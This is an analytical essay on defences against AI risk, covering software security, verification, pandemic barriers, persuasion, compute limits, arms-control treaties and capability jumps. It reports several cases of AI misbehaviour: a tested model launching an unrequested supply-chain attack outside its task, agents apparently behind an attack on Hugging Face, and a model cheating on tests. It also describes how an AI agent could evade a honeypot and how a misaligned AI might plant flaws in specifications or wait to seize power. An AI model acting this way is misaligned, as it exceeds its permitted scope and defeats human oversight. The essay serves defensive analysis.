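In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start on a larger scale. Under Project Glasswing it offered its strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about a dozen large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Mythos found flaws that had gone unnoticed for years, including one that had survived 27 years of human review, as Benjamin Todd notes in *What would actually reduce AI risk*. At the launch Anthropic said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired. This was partly because the finds were recent, but it also shows that repair is slower than discovery.

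In February, OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to vetted defenders. In September, it publicly released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and planned to give defenders less restricted access through a programme called Daybreak.

A head start is useful only if it is longer than the time defenders need. Suppose attackers get an equally good model six months later, and finding and fixing take two of those months. If half of the remaining machines install the repairs each month, about 6% are still exposed when the attackers catch up. If it takes six months for half of them to do so, 63% are. (The numbers are invented, but the second case is closer to life for hospitals and factories.)

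The UK's AI Security Institute has measured how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so a well-guarded company would be harder to break into. In May the institute reported that progress on its cyber tasks was faster than the earlier trend. In September it tested a pre-release version of Astra in full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack and the targets were outside the task, so the result reflects the model's tendencies as well as its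 abilities.

Together, these figures don't clearly show an advantage for attackers or defenders. Anyone can now find flaws with few resources. Large software companies with automatic updates may already be on the part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve that favours defenders, but I doubt that most other organisations are.

### Proving that software is correct

Repairs protect against known flaws, while formal verification can also rule out flaws that nobody has found yet. Programmers write a specification, an exact mathematical statement of what a program must and must not do, and then prove that the code meets it for every possible input. A separate, much simpler program checks the proof. If the proof is sound, no attacker can make the code break its specification.

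The standard example of formally verified software is seL4, the core of an operating system. It has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying a web browser with millions of lines would be impractical. AI could change this, because proofs are laborious to write but easy to check. The AI need not be trustworthy, since a false proof would fail the check.

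Software that has been proved secure can still be attacked. The specification may leave something out. In 2017 researchers broke the encryption of most Wi-Fi networks, although others had proved important parts of the protocol secure. The proofs did not cover what happens when a device reinstalls a key it has already used. A proof about software also assumes that the chip behaves as its manual describes, but attackers have found ways to read secrets from a chip's timing. And a proof can't stop an employee from giving away a password. If an AI writes the specification, people would have to check it very carefully, because a misaligned AI that could not get a flaw past the proof checker might put one in the specification instead.

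In cyber defence, verified code and programming languages that rule out whole classes of mistake work against any attacker, as long as their assumptions hold. Most of the world's security relies instead on defences such as patches and virus scanners, which work mainly against methods that someone has already found.

### Slowing a pandemic

Defenders against biological attacks have one natural advantage. Every respiratory pathogen has to get from one person's lungs to another's, and a barrier in the air works even if nobody knows what the pathogen is. Discouraging attackers has a limited effect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to cause mass destruction would cut the risk from weapons of this kind by only 5% or 10%, since a single group might be enough.

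Todd describes a sequence of defences. Laboratories regularly read the genetic material in wastewater and flag anything growing exponentially, even if nobody has seen it before. Governments hand out protective equipment to essential workers so that food, power and hospitals keep going. Filters and ultraviolet lamps clean the air in buildings. Vaccines come last, to prevent the disease from returning.

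| Defence | Rough cost | Lead time | Works against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater sequencing | About $16,000 in materials for one very large run, or $830,000 a year for a weekly one | Months to set up, then about a week from sample to result | Any spreading pathogen that people shed in sufficient amounts |
| Reusable respirators | About $30 each, or $1.5 billion for 50 million workers | Days from a stockpile, months if factories must expand first | Nearly anything airborne |
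| Far-ultraviolet lamps | Several hundred to a few thousand dollars each | Years to fit out buildings | Most airborne microbes |
| mRNA vaccines | $15 to $20 a dose in early US covid contracts | About 11 months in 2020, with an international target of 100 days | The pathogen they are designed for, and close relatives |

Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, an alarm ten days sooner means about a tenth as many infections when the response begins. The earlier alarm would help less against a pathogen that spreads for months before making people ill, unless laboratories sequence enough genetic material to detect it while it is still rare.

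Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, damages microbes but hardly gets past the dead outer layer of human skin, so people can stay in the room while the lamps are on. Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that five such lamps cut live airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by about 98%. The lamps also produce some ozone, and there is little evidence yet on the effects of decades of exposure.

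Scientists published the genetic sequence of the covid virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March. Most of the next nine months went on trials, with manufacturing alongside. AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore save little time unless regulators also prepared quicker ways to test them. Forethought suggests a different use for AI, in contact-tracing apps that give each person advice based on detailed information about their exposure.

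Several imperfect measures can together stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would infect three others. If masks halve transmission, clean air cuts the remainder by 40% and sick people staying at home cuts what is then left by 30%, the number falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the outbreak dies out. For a disease as contagious as measles, which can spread from one person to 15, the same measures leave 3.15, and the outbreak keeps growing. A pathogen that persisted in soil or water would be worse still, since people cannot wear masks forever.

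These barriers are the strongest case in the field for defence against any attacker. Screening DNA orders is more fragile. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign known toxins so that their sequences looked different, and many got past the screening software. After suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Like a software patch, the update fixed only the weaknesses that researchers had found.

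### Does AI already help amateurs make pathogens?

How urgently biological defences are needed depends partly on whether AI lets unskilled people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. Half could use AI and the internet, and half only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

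About four people succeeded with AI and five without it, so the trial provides little evidence about the size of any effect. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would nearly double the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

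The trial is still the best evidence of its kind, and it counts against the claim that the AI of the time could enable any amateur to do a virologist's work. But it tested models from mid-2025, and by October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a similar trial of newer ones. The trial also doesn't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who may gain more from it because they can already do the manual work that most of the novices failed at.

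### Persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than changes in questionnaire answers. Still, persuading someone to give to charity in one conversation is very different from persuading a voter to change sides in an election, where people hear from both campaigns, or persuading an official to switch off a safeguard.

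An earlier study from Hackenburg's group, with nearly 77,000 participants, suggests how the AI persuades people. It found in 2025 that models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims, and that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Fact-checkers can look for the inaccurate claims, but this doesn't help against a model that picks only true facts and leaves out the inconvenient ones.

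Tools that detect AI-written text have improved. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023, after reporting that it caught only 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. By 2025, the best commercial detector made almost no errors on longer passages in independent tests, though short messages remained harder. People are bad at spotting AI text without these tools. Researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating forum over several months, apparently without users noticing.

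Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not reliably identify manipulation, because many honest people write with AI and humans can write manipulative messages themselves. Signed records of where a picture or recording came from are more robust because they work whatever tool a forger uses, but they prove only origin. Buterin favours Community Notes, the system on X that attaches a correction to a post when people who usually disagree find the correction helpful. It can't help with a private conversation between a person and a chatbot, because nobody else sees the messages.

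Defences are weakest against persuasion. Almost all of them work against known tricks, and none protects against unfamiliar ones the way a mask protects against unfamiliar pathogens. The most promising defence may be a personal AI that argues back. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that a conversation with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The same result shows that AI can change firmly held beliefs, and someone has to choose which beliefs it changes.

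### Finding a rogue AI

A misaligned AI that escaped from its developer would need computers to run on, so defenders could in principle look for its behaviour or its hardware, but neither method is well developed.

One way to detect AI attackers by their behaviour is a "honeypot", a fake server that invites attack. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, hid instructions in the text that their server sent to intruders. A human hacker or a simple script would normally ignore an instruction to run some odd command, but a language model might obey it, and would reply faster than a person could type. In about eight million attack attempts, they found eight possible AI agents, at a time when such agents were rare. A model warned about the trick could avoid detection by ignoring the instructions and waiting a few seconds before replying. Companies also now run huge numbers of legitimate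 agents, so signs that a visitor is an AI are much weaker evidence of an attack than they were.

Identifying whose AI carried out an attack can also be slow. Hugging Face was attacked on 11–13 July 2026, but OpenAI took until 20 July to find that its own agents were probably responsible, and those agents were still running on computers OpenAI controlled.

Todd points out that nobody can currently track all the computers an escaped AI might be using or shut them down quickly, although engineers could design chips that make this possible. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities, but an AI with stolen money could pay a person to sign up, and one that was good at hacking might not need to rent computers.

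Buterin's proposed brake on compute could stop an AI without anyone having to find it. Large AI chips would run only if they received three signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies. The same signatures would cover every chip, so the bodies could not keep one company running and stop the others. This protects against favouritism, but the bodies could stop a hidden AI only by stopping nearly all advanced AI worldwide, including any that hospitals, banks and security teams had come to depend on. Consumer devices would be exempt to avoid putting a kill switch in people's laptops, so a rogue AI small enough to run on laptops would survive.

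## How agreements and institutions weaken over time

Buterin's brake would stop large AI chips but not laptops, and as methods improve, smaller machines can do more. A treaty limit on compute weakens for the same reason, even if everyone who signed it obeys. Governments may also lose the fear that made them sign, and the public bodies that enforce the rules may change as AI takes over people's work. All of this can happen without a sudden jump in capability.

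### How soon a covert project catches up

Suppose the leading developers pause. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, then after t months it has fallen to 2^(−t/h) of what the leaders used. A covert project with a share f of the leaders' compute matches the paused frontier when that fraction has fallen to f, which gives

t = h × log₂(1/f)

For example, a project with an eighth of the leaders' compute has to wait for three halvings, which is 24 months if each halving takes eight months. The formula assumes that the project has access to every improvement in methods, wherever it was made.

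*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates the halving time at 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, based on models from 2012 to 2023. Carlsmith's eight-month rate comes from this paper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also relies on a 2024 study for its estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six each year.

Most newer estimates give a faster rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and tests on a common scale, and its main method gives a factor of about six. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a researcher who worked on some of these estimates gives a best guess of ten, counting all stages of training. The highest figure here, 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

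| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Catch-up with 10% of the compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3-fold | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months | 31 months |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| MIRI's upper figure | 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

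The researcher's 80% range is 2-fold to 50-fold, so a project with 10% of the compute might need anywhere from 7 to 40 months. One published estimate could be up to nine times too fast because it assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time.

MIRI's figure is higher partly because it measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a given test score fell between 2023 and 2025. This progress includes the advantages of following someone else, such as training on the output of the leader's model. It is therefore the right measure for a project trying to match a paused frontier, provided the project can still use the leaders' models. Aaron Scher, who did the analysis, got a factor of 16 or about 60, depending on how he averaged the results, and his overall expectation was 20.

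In the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic said the method seemed unreliable because its results for individual scores ranged from about 1.2 to more than 19,000. The critic also said that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute had skewed the results. When Scher removed both, the higher average fell only to 44 and the lower one stayed at 16, so the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought newer models did better partly because developers had trained them for the tests. But Scher and the critic made similar forecasts for one strong model. Scher expected the compute needed to match it to fall 20-fold in the year to September 2026, and the critic expected about 13-fold. Both thought the old threefold estimate was too low for catching up.

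Matching the paused frontier may not be dangerous if the leaders stopped before the dangerous level. Suppose that level needs ten times as much compute as the paused frontier did. A project with 10% of the leaders' compute then has to make up a factor of 100, which takes 53 months at the oldest rate, compared with 27 months to match the frontier. It would probably take longer, because the project would have nobody to copy beyond the frontier.

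The project could also get more computing for its money over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before. If the project could keep buying new chips on a fixed budget, the 27 months would shrink to about 21. This is another reason to track new chips from the factory.

### Whether a pause slows the research too

These rates come from years when thousands of researchers were competing and had more and more computing power to use. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause leaves both fewer people working on capabilities and less compute for experiments. If the halving time doubled, every waiting time in the table would double too.

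Large experiments matter because many ideas that work in small tests fail in big models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also found that the value of some methods depends heavily on scale. Replacing the LSTM, an older type of language model, with the transformer used in modern models cut the compute needed 6-fold in training runs of 10^15 FLOP, but 26-fold in runs of 3 × 10^16. Much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a stream of new ideas may therefore have come from using a few ideas in ever larger models, which a cap on training runs would prevent.

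The effect is probably weaker for a serious covert project. Gundlach and colleagues experimented with runs of up to 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23. They estimate that ten years of better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain in runs of 10^16 FLOP, but one H100 chip can finish a run of that size in under half a minute. A hidden site with thousands of chips would do much larger runs, where better algorithms help much more. Epoch AI also attributes much recent progress to better training data, and a cap on large runs may not slow work on data as much.

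The research could also continue because AI could automate it and because states may be unable to check whether their rivals have stopped. Carlsmith worries that, even if compute is controlled, each government might continue algorithmic research in secret because it expects the others to.

### Limits that tighten

Scher's group at MIRI has proposed a halt that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, the limit would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP after two years and 5.5 × 10^21 after five to hold capability at the same level. A hundred H100s could complete a run at the five-year limit in less than two days.

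If methods improved sixfold each year, the limit after five years would be about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in four days. This estimate is probably too pessimistic if better methods help less in small runs. But inspectors who started with large data centres would still eventually have to monitor machines that many universities own. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a great deal of compute from the start.

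Negotiators could instead set the first limit lower than safety requires. A limit eight times stricter than necessary would last two years at the eight-month rate before it had to change, but only 14 months at the sixfold rate. However, the agreement would ban harmless training in the meantime.

If every reduction in the limit requires a new agreement, any party can block it, and delay weakens the treaty. Delay no longer weakens the treaty if the limit falls automatically unless the parties vote to keep it. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress has come unevenly, with long quiet periods between a few major changes of design, so the parties would also need to review the schedule of reductions regularly and be able to tighten it early.

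Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could limit compute and be reasonably confident that this would prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years, and possibly much longer. He doubts such limits could hold for decades.

### What made arms control treaties last

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues) examines 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026 with no successor, which left the American and Russian nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring framework for the first time in decades.

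This is strong evidence that governments have largely stopped making verified agreements, but it does not show how long existing agreements last. Older treaties can remain in force even when nobody signs new ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, dates from the 1990s, has its own inspectors and is still in force.

In *Trust but Quantify*, a second study of the same database, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored the verification in 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of checks and the access inspectors get. The table adds what has since happened to some of the agreements.

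| Agreement | Verification score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 59 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 57 | Expired in 2026 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | 54 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 49 | The United States withdrew in 2018 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 14 | In force |

All four agreements with the strongest verification have ended or lost a main party, while the three with weak verification survive. This does not show that inspections destroy treaties. The START treaties had expiry dates, and the surviving treaties do not. States also find it easier to keep a promise not to do something few of them want to do, such as putting nuclear weapons on the seabed. And a treaty can remain in force while a party breaks it. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for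 years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective way to check compliance.

An AI agreement would forbid something its members badly want, so it resembles the treaties at the top of the table. Miars and colleagues think those treaties got strong verification because the United States and the Soviet Union were equally motivated and able to demand it from each other. Tefera and colleagues add that the most durable systems arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tests it against the treaties that failed.

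The conditions that led countries to sign an agreement can later disappear. If one country develops better chips or a stronger army, it has less to gain from restraint. After a long period without accidents, a new government may conclude that the danger was exaggerated, even though the agreement is what prevented the accidents. Carlsmith cites changes of political leadership as one reason to doubt that restraint can last for decades.

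Even a small yearly chance of withdrawal adds up. If two governments each had a 3% chance of leaving in any year, the agreement would have a 74% chance of lasting five years, 51% of lasting the 11 years that Plan A requires, and 16% of lasting 30. The 3% is invented, and the real risk would rise and fall with events. An agreement is therefore more useful if each year brings some lasting benefit, such as better alignment research, than if all the benefits depend on it lasting its full term.

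For autonomous weapons, Tefera and colleagues suggest starting without the great powers. They point to the ban on cluster munitions, whose supporters set a two-year deadline, allowed voting so that no state had a veto, and included campaign groups. The ban attracted 111 signatories, but not the United States, Russia or China. This approach could spread AI standards, but it would be a poor way to limit the most advanced training, which is concentrated in the United States and China.

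### Politics after early AI

An agreement that survives still needs competent governments to run it. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht argues that the first human-level AI could damage governments just before they have to make their most important decisions. He expects a gap, probably of years, between the widespread use of such systems and superintelligence. He thinks most politicians will take superintelligence seriously only during that gap, and by then politics may be in turmoil.

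AI could quickly replace many office workers. The losses would fall on young people and on wealthy, politically active groups in every region, and could lead to crackdowns on AI or to welfare promises that governments cannot afford. Countries without access to the best systems might see whole industries collapse. Some might attack a rival before AI makes it too strong. Officials would receive urgent warnings about so many subjects that they would struggle to identify the most important ones.

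Carlsmith expects political will for restraint to grow as AI starts to transform the world. Even if it does, a frightened government may act badly. It might, for example, ban AI from offices to protect jobs but leave secret research on more capable systems alone.

The arms control record suggests that fear can also produce good institutions. But the late Cold War treaties came from a danger that the American and Soviet governments both recognised and shared. Mass unemployment and unequal access to AI create conflict, the first within countries and the second between them, so neither gives governments an obvious reason to cooperate.

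Leicht recommends working with unions and political parties on the labour market before the subject becomes partisan, spreading access to advanced AI among countries, and bringing more people who understand AI into government. He thinks it is mostly too early to write specific policies for superintelligence. This is sensible for laws that depend on how the technology turns out, but poor advice for monitoring hardware, which takes years to develop and would not be ready when politicians wanted it. Spreading access could also make covert projects easier, particularly if it means releasing competitive open models, as one of his suggestions does.

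### Gradual disempowerment

Institutions could also weaken without any political crisis. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., ICML 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI ever tries to seize power. It would be enough for AI to become more competitive than humans in nearly every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.

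The argument assumes that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can strike, refuse to cooperate or demand something in return. If AI does the work and the companies that own it pay most of the taxes, people lose much of this bargaining power. Companies could then use their political influence to remove rules that protect human jobs, which would weaken people's position further.

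The change might be hard to see in an AI safety agency. The agency could keep its legal powers and pass every audit while AI systems did more of its work and the AI industry provided more of the government's income. To stop a dangerous training run, the government would then have to give up income it depended on, acting on advice from AI systems that few officials could check.

The most direct objection to this argument concerns its economic part. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that people would stop earning wages but points out that some would still own capital and receive a large income from it. Other critics add that owners and voters with honest AI advisers would notice if institutions stopped serving them, and could respond through elections or the courts.

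This is a good reason to doubt that humans as a whole would lose control, but a weaker reason to doubt that most people would, since only a small fraction own much capital. Even if each person had an excellent AI adviser, they could still lose to better-organised opponents. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that a corporation's AIs can share information and pursue one strategy, while millions of personal AIs serve people who want different things.

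Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment more broadly. These scenarios include many feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process, so society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. They also react to what they expect, just as depositors who fear a bank failure can cause one. The expectation of superintelligence could therefore cause a sharp break in society before the technology exists.

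The slowdowns of 2026 support part of this criticism, since experts and companies did respond to danger. But they were responding to break-ins that anyone could recognise as a problem, and a slow loss of influence may produce no such event. Strikes and mass refusal also work best while employers and governments still need people, so opposition has its best chance early.

Conflict could damage protections as well as save them. A movement against AI might force a government to strengthen its safety agency, or it might bring down the government that negotiated the treaty. Jedlička's criticism is a reason to think a smooth decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that the alternative would be safer.

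### What AI tools could do about it

AI is most likely to weaken an agreed limit by speeding up algorithmic research. If automation tripled the speed of progress, a covert project with 10% of the leaders' compute would catch up in about nine months instead of 27. Inspectors, human or AI, could not easily detect such research, so blocking the use of the best permitted models for it would protect the limit more directly than better inspection afterwards.

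The prospects for treaties are better. AI forecasters could estimate how fast methods are improving and recommend when to lower the limit. Mediation tools could help governments renegotiate when the balance between them changes, before the weaker party withdraws. But mediation cannot help much if AI has given one side such a large advantage that it no longer wants a deal.

A public agency that uses AI to read thousands of safety reports can keep up with the companies it regulates, which addresses Leicht's worry about slow governments. But if it then dismisses the staff who used to read them, nobody may be left who can tell when the AI is wrong. The agency could reduce this risk by having people recheck a random sample of the reports and by keeping enough trained staff to take over if the system fails. Both measures would cost money every year, and the better the AI performed, the harder it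 would be to justify the expense.

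## Whether a capability jump would defeat the protections

A safety agency that keeps trained staff and rechecks its AI's reports can probably cope with AI that improves a little each month. It would be much worse off if AI went from the level of good human experts to far beyond them in a few months, because the inspectors, treaties and repaired software would all predate any experience with AI that capable.

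### The bypass argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into "Before" and "After". Before, AI is too weak to kill everyone, so people can make mistakes, study them and try again. After, a serious mistake may leave nobody to learn from it. People have to design and test everything Before, but it has to work After. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls this getting it right on the "first critical try". He and Soares are mainly concerned with alignment, but the reasoning carries over to protections in the outside world:

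1. People build and test their protections while their strongest opponents are humans and weaker AIs.
2. A superintelligence will find ways around those protections that the designers did not foresee.
3. If it is misaligned and gets around them once, people may never have the chance to repair them.

If all three premises are true, a good record against early AI is weak evidence that the protections would hold later.

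Yudkowsky often supports the second premise with chess. Someone who plays against a much stronger program can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. But the analogy assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster can usually beat the best program if the program starts without its queen, and protections are meant to give people a similar advantage by leaving a rogue AI short of computers, money and human helpers. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that chess has fixed rules known to both players, while nobody has a complete list of what is possible in biology, human psychology or computer hardware. The premise is therefore more convincing for protections that work against known methods of attack than for those that take away something any attack would need.

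The third premise allows for warnings. An AI that tried to seize power too early and failed would alert everyone, as the break-in at Hugging Face alerted people to a smaller danger. But an AI that understood its position would have reason to wait until it expected to win, so the failures people see will tend to come from less capable or less patient systems.

The argument also weakens the case for some protections much more than for others. Software defences and AI inspectors would have to withstand the superintelligence, while a limit on training has to withstand governments and companies, perhaps with help from early AI. If the limit succeeds, there is no superintelligence to get around it. In the worked example from the first section, restraint and better defences together cut the later risk from 0.27 to 0.12. If superintelligence defeated every defence, the chance of defences failing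 would be 1, and restraint would still halve the risk, from 0.30 to 0.15.

### Three ways to miss the sweet spot

Carlsmith hopes people can strengthen their protections during the sweet spot, but he describes several ways this could fail, which need different responses.

There may be no period when AI can radically improve the protections but can't yet disempower humanity. In cybersecurity the useful and dangerous abilities are nearly the same, since a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for itself. Still, the AI of 2026 found software flaws that had survived decades of human review and came close to the best human forecasters, with no sign that it could have disempowered humanity. This is evidence that safe AI can help somewhat, but it doesn't settle whether safe AI can help enough. People who think it can't should want to stop development earlier and rely on human work.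 As of early 2024, MIRI's leaders held roughly this view and hoped that people with enhanced intelligence would eventually solve alignment.

The sweet spot may exist but pass too quickly. How long it lasts depends on how wide a range of capabilities it covers, how fast AI improves, and whether developers slow down. If it covers a year of progress at the 2026 pace, but AI research is by then moving ten times faster, it lasts about five weeks. The obvious response is to slow down once AI reaches the sweet spot, although Carlsmith notes that it may be hard to tell when that has happened.

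Even if there is enough time, people may fail to get good protective work out of the AI. One reason, Amadori argues in *The Three Filters*, is that capabilities are easier to measure than safety. Engineers can let a computer try thousands of changes and keep those that raise a test score, but a person with good judgement has to look at each change meant to make a model safer. Capabilities can therefore improve faster than safety, which is limited by how fast people can work. Amadori works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on superintelligence, but writes here in a personal capacity.

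Competition makes this worse. Amadori expects companies to make AI just safe enough that customers will use it. A programmer will put up with a model that sometimes cheats on its tests if the programmer usually catches the cheating. When a company first hands its AI research to such a model, most of the evidence that the model is safe will come from common tasks with quick results, which are unlike AI research.

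This is a good argument about alignment research. Among other protections, it applies much more to treaties and emergency laws than to forecasts and software proofs, which are easier to check. AI might therefore improve the world's software very quickly while agreements and public agencies fall behind. Better ways of checking the AI's work would help, and a slowdown would help only if people used the time to develop them.

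### Compressed change

How much time people would have depends on how quickly AI speeds up research. The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

The argument starts with the number of AI researchers that the world's computers could run. Each year, better methods let developers run about ten times as many AIs of a given ability on the same chips, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5 times. Together these trends would multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. This difference has little effect on total research effort while AI does very little of the research. But if AI and humans each contribute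 one unit, then a year later AI contributes 25 units and humans contribute 1.04, so total research effort has grown thirteenfold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of these trends to slow within a decade, as training runs reach limits on electricity and other inputs. Their argument also depends on AI matching human researchers while the trends are still strong. Thirteen times as much research effort produces fewer than thirteen times as many discoveries, because many experiments take a fixed amount of time. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up much more than drug development or particle physics.

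In one thought experiment about how faster technological progress would affect institutions, the events of 1925 to 2025 happen in ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". People would not think any faster, so the effect would be as if technology kept its normal pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

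The default course of events in *AI 2040* is more abrupt. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 unless governments intervene, and in its scenario superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that beats the top human experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe technological change at ten times the normal pace, which would fit only 20 months of ordinary change into those two months. Both claims could be true, because AI's abilities could jump while factories, medicine and armies took longer to change.

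Governments could not negotiate and set up a serious treaty in two months. On that timetable, the world would face superintelligence with roughly the institutions it had when AI first outperformed experts. The timetable is a judgement by a small group of forecasters, who often revise their estimates. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project moved its estimates earlier, including Kokotajlo's median for automated coding, which had been late 2029.

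### What can wait for later AI

Some people who expect superintelligence think only alignment needs attention now. They argue that if alignment fails, the other protections will not matter, and if it succeeds, superintelligence can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today will bring little benefit after that AI arrives.

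A problem may arrive before the AI that could solve it. For instance, AI might disrupt public debate before it is good enough to help govern that disruption. Some work also takes years however capable AI becomes, because politicians serve fixed terms, officials need time to learn, and states need time to negotiate. Early rules can also last a long time. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could influence how many drones they build later.

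Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will develop superintelligence first. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of having everything, so they could agree now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A capability jump would shorten the time for negotiation, and if it gave one country superintelligence first, that country would no longer have this reason to sign.

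Most of the protections contain some work that can wait and some that can't:

| Protection | Work that later AI could do quickly | Work that needs an early start |
|---|---|---|
| Secure software | Finding and repairing flaws | Replacing equipment that cannot accept updates |
| Defence against pandemics | Designing a vaccine | Stockpiling masks and preparing faster trials |
| Limits on AI computing | Analysing records for signs of cheating | Tracking new chips and negotiating access for inspectors |
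| AI advice for governments | Producing forecasts and comparing policies | Approving secure systems and training officials to use them |

Early work can also make AI useful to governments sooner. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best models available to the public. If a ministry needs six months to approve a new model, a two-month capability jump will be over before its officials can use any model that appeared during it.

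### Could defenders copy the attacker?

The second premise of the bypass argument is about methods that people fail to foresee, but equally capable AI on their side might find the same methods. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) develops this idea for a world in which a misaligned AI controls 1% of resources and humans control 99%.

He assumes that a group of humans with aligned AI and similar resources could match whatever the misaligned AI could do to gain lasting influence. The influence they gain must be flexible, because people don't yet know what they will want in the long run. Humans could then divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the misaligned AI and each copying its strategy. With 100 equal players, each can expect one hundredth of the total, so humans keep 99%. In practice they might do better, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful.

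Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, though he considers it a good enough approximation to work with. He lists eleven ways it could fail and regards a failure to align AI as the most important. In several of the others, the misaligned AI does something that would not work for the majority:

| What the misaligned AI does | Why humans cannot do the same |
|---|---|
| Releases a plague or ruins ecosystems, or threatens to | Humans need to stay alive, and the AI may not need them |
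| Manipulates the people whose wishes guide the aligned AIs | Its own aims do not depend on what any person wants |
| Threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything | The majority has more to lose |
| Combines forces with other AIs by writing down an exact compromise between their aims | Human aims are harder to state, so people need slower forms of government |
| Spends everything it has on gaining influence | Humans also spend resources on living well |

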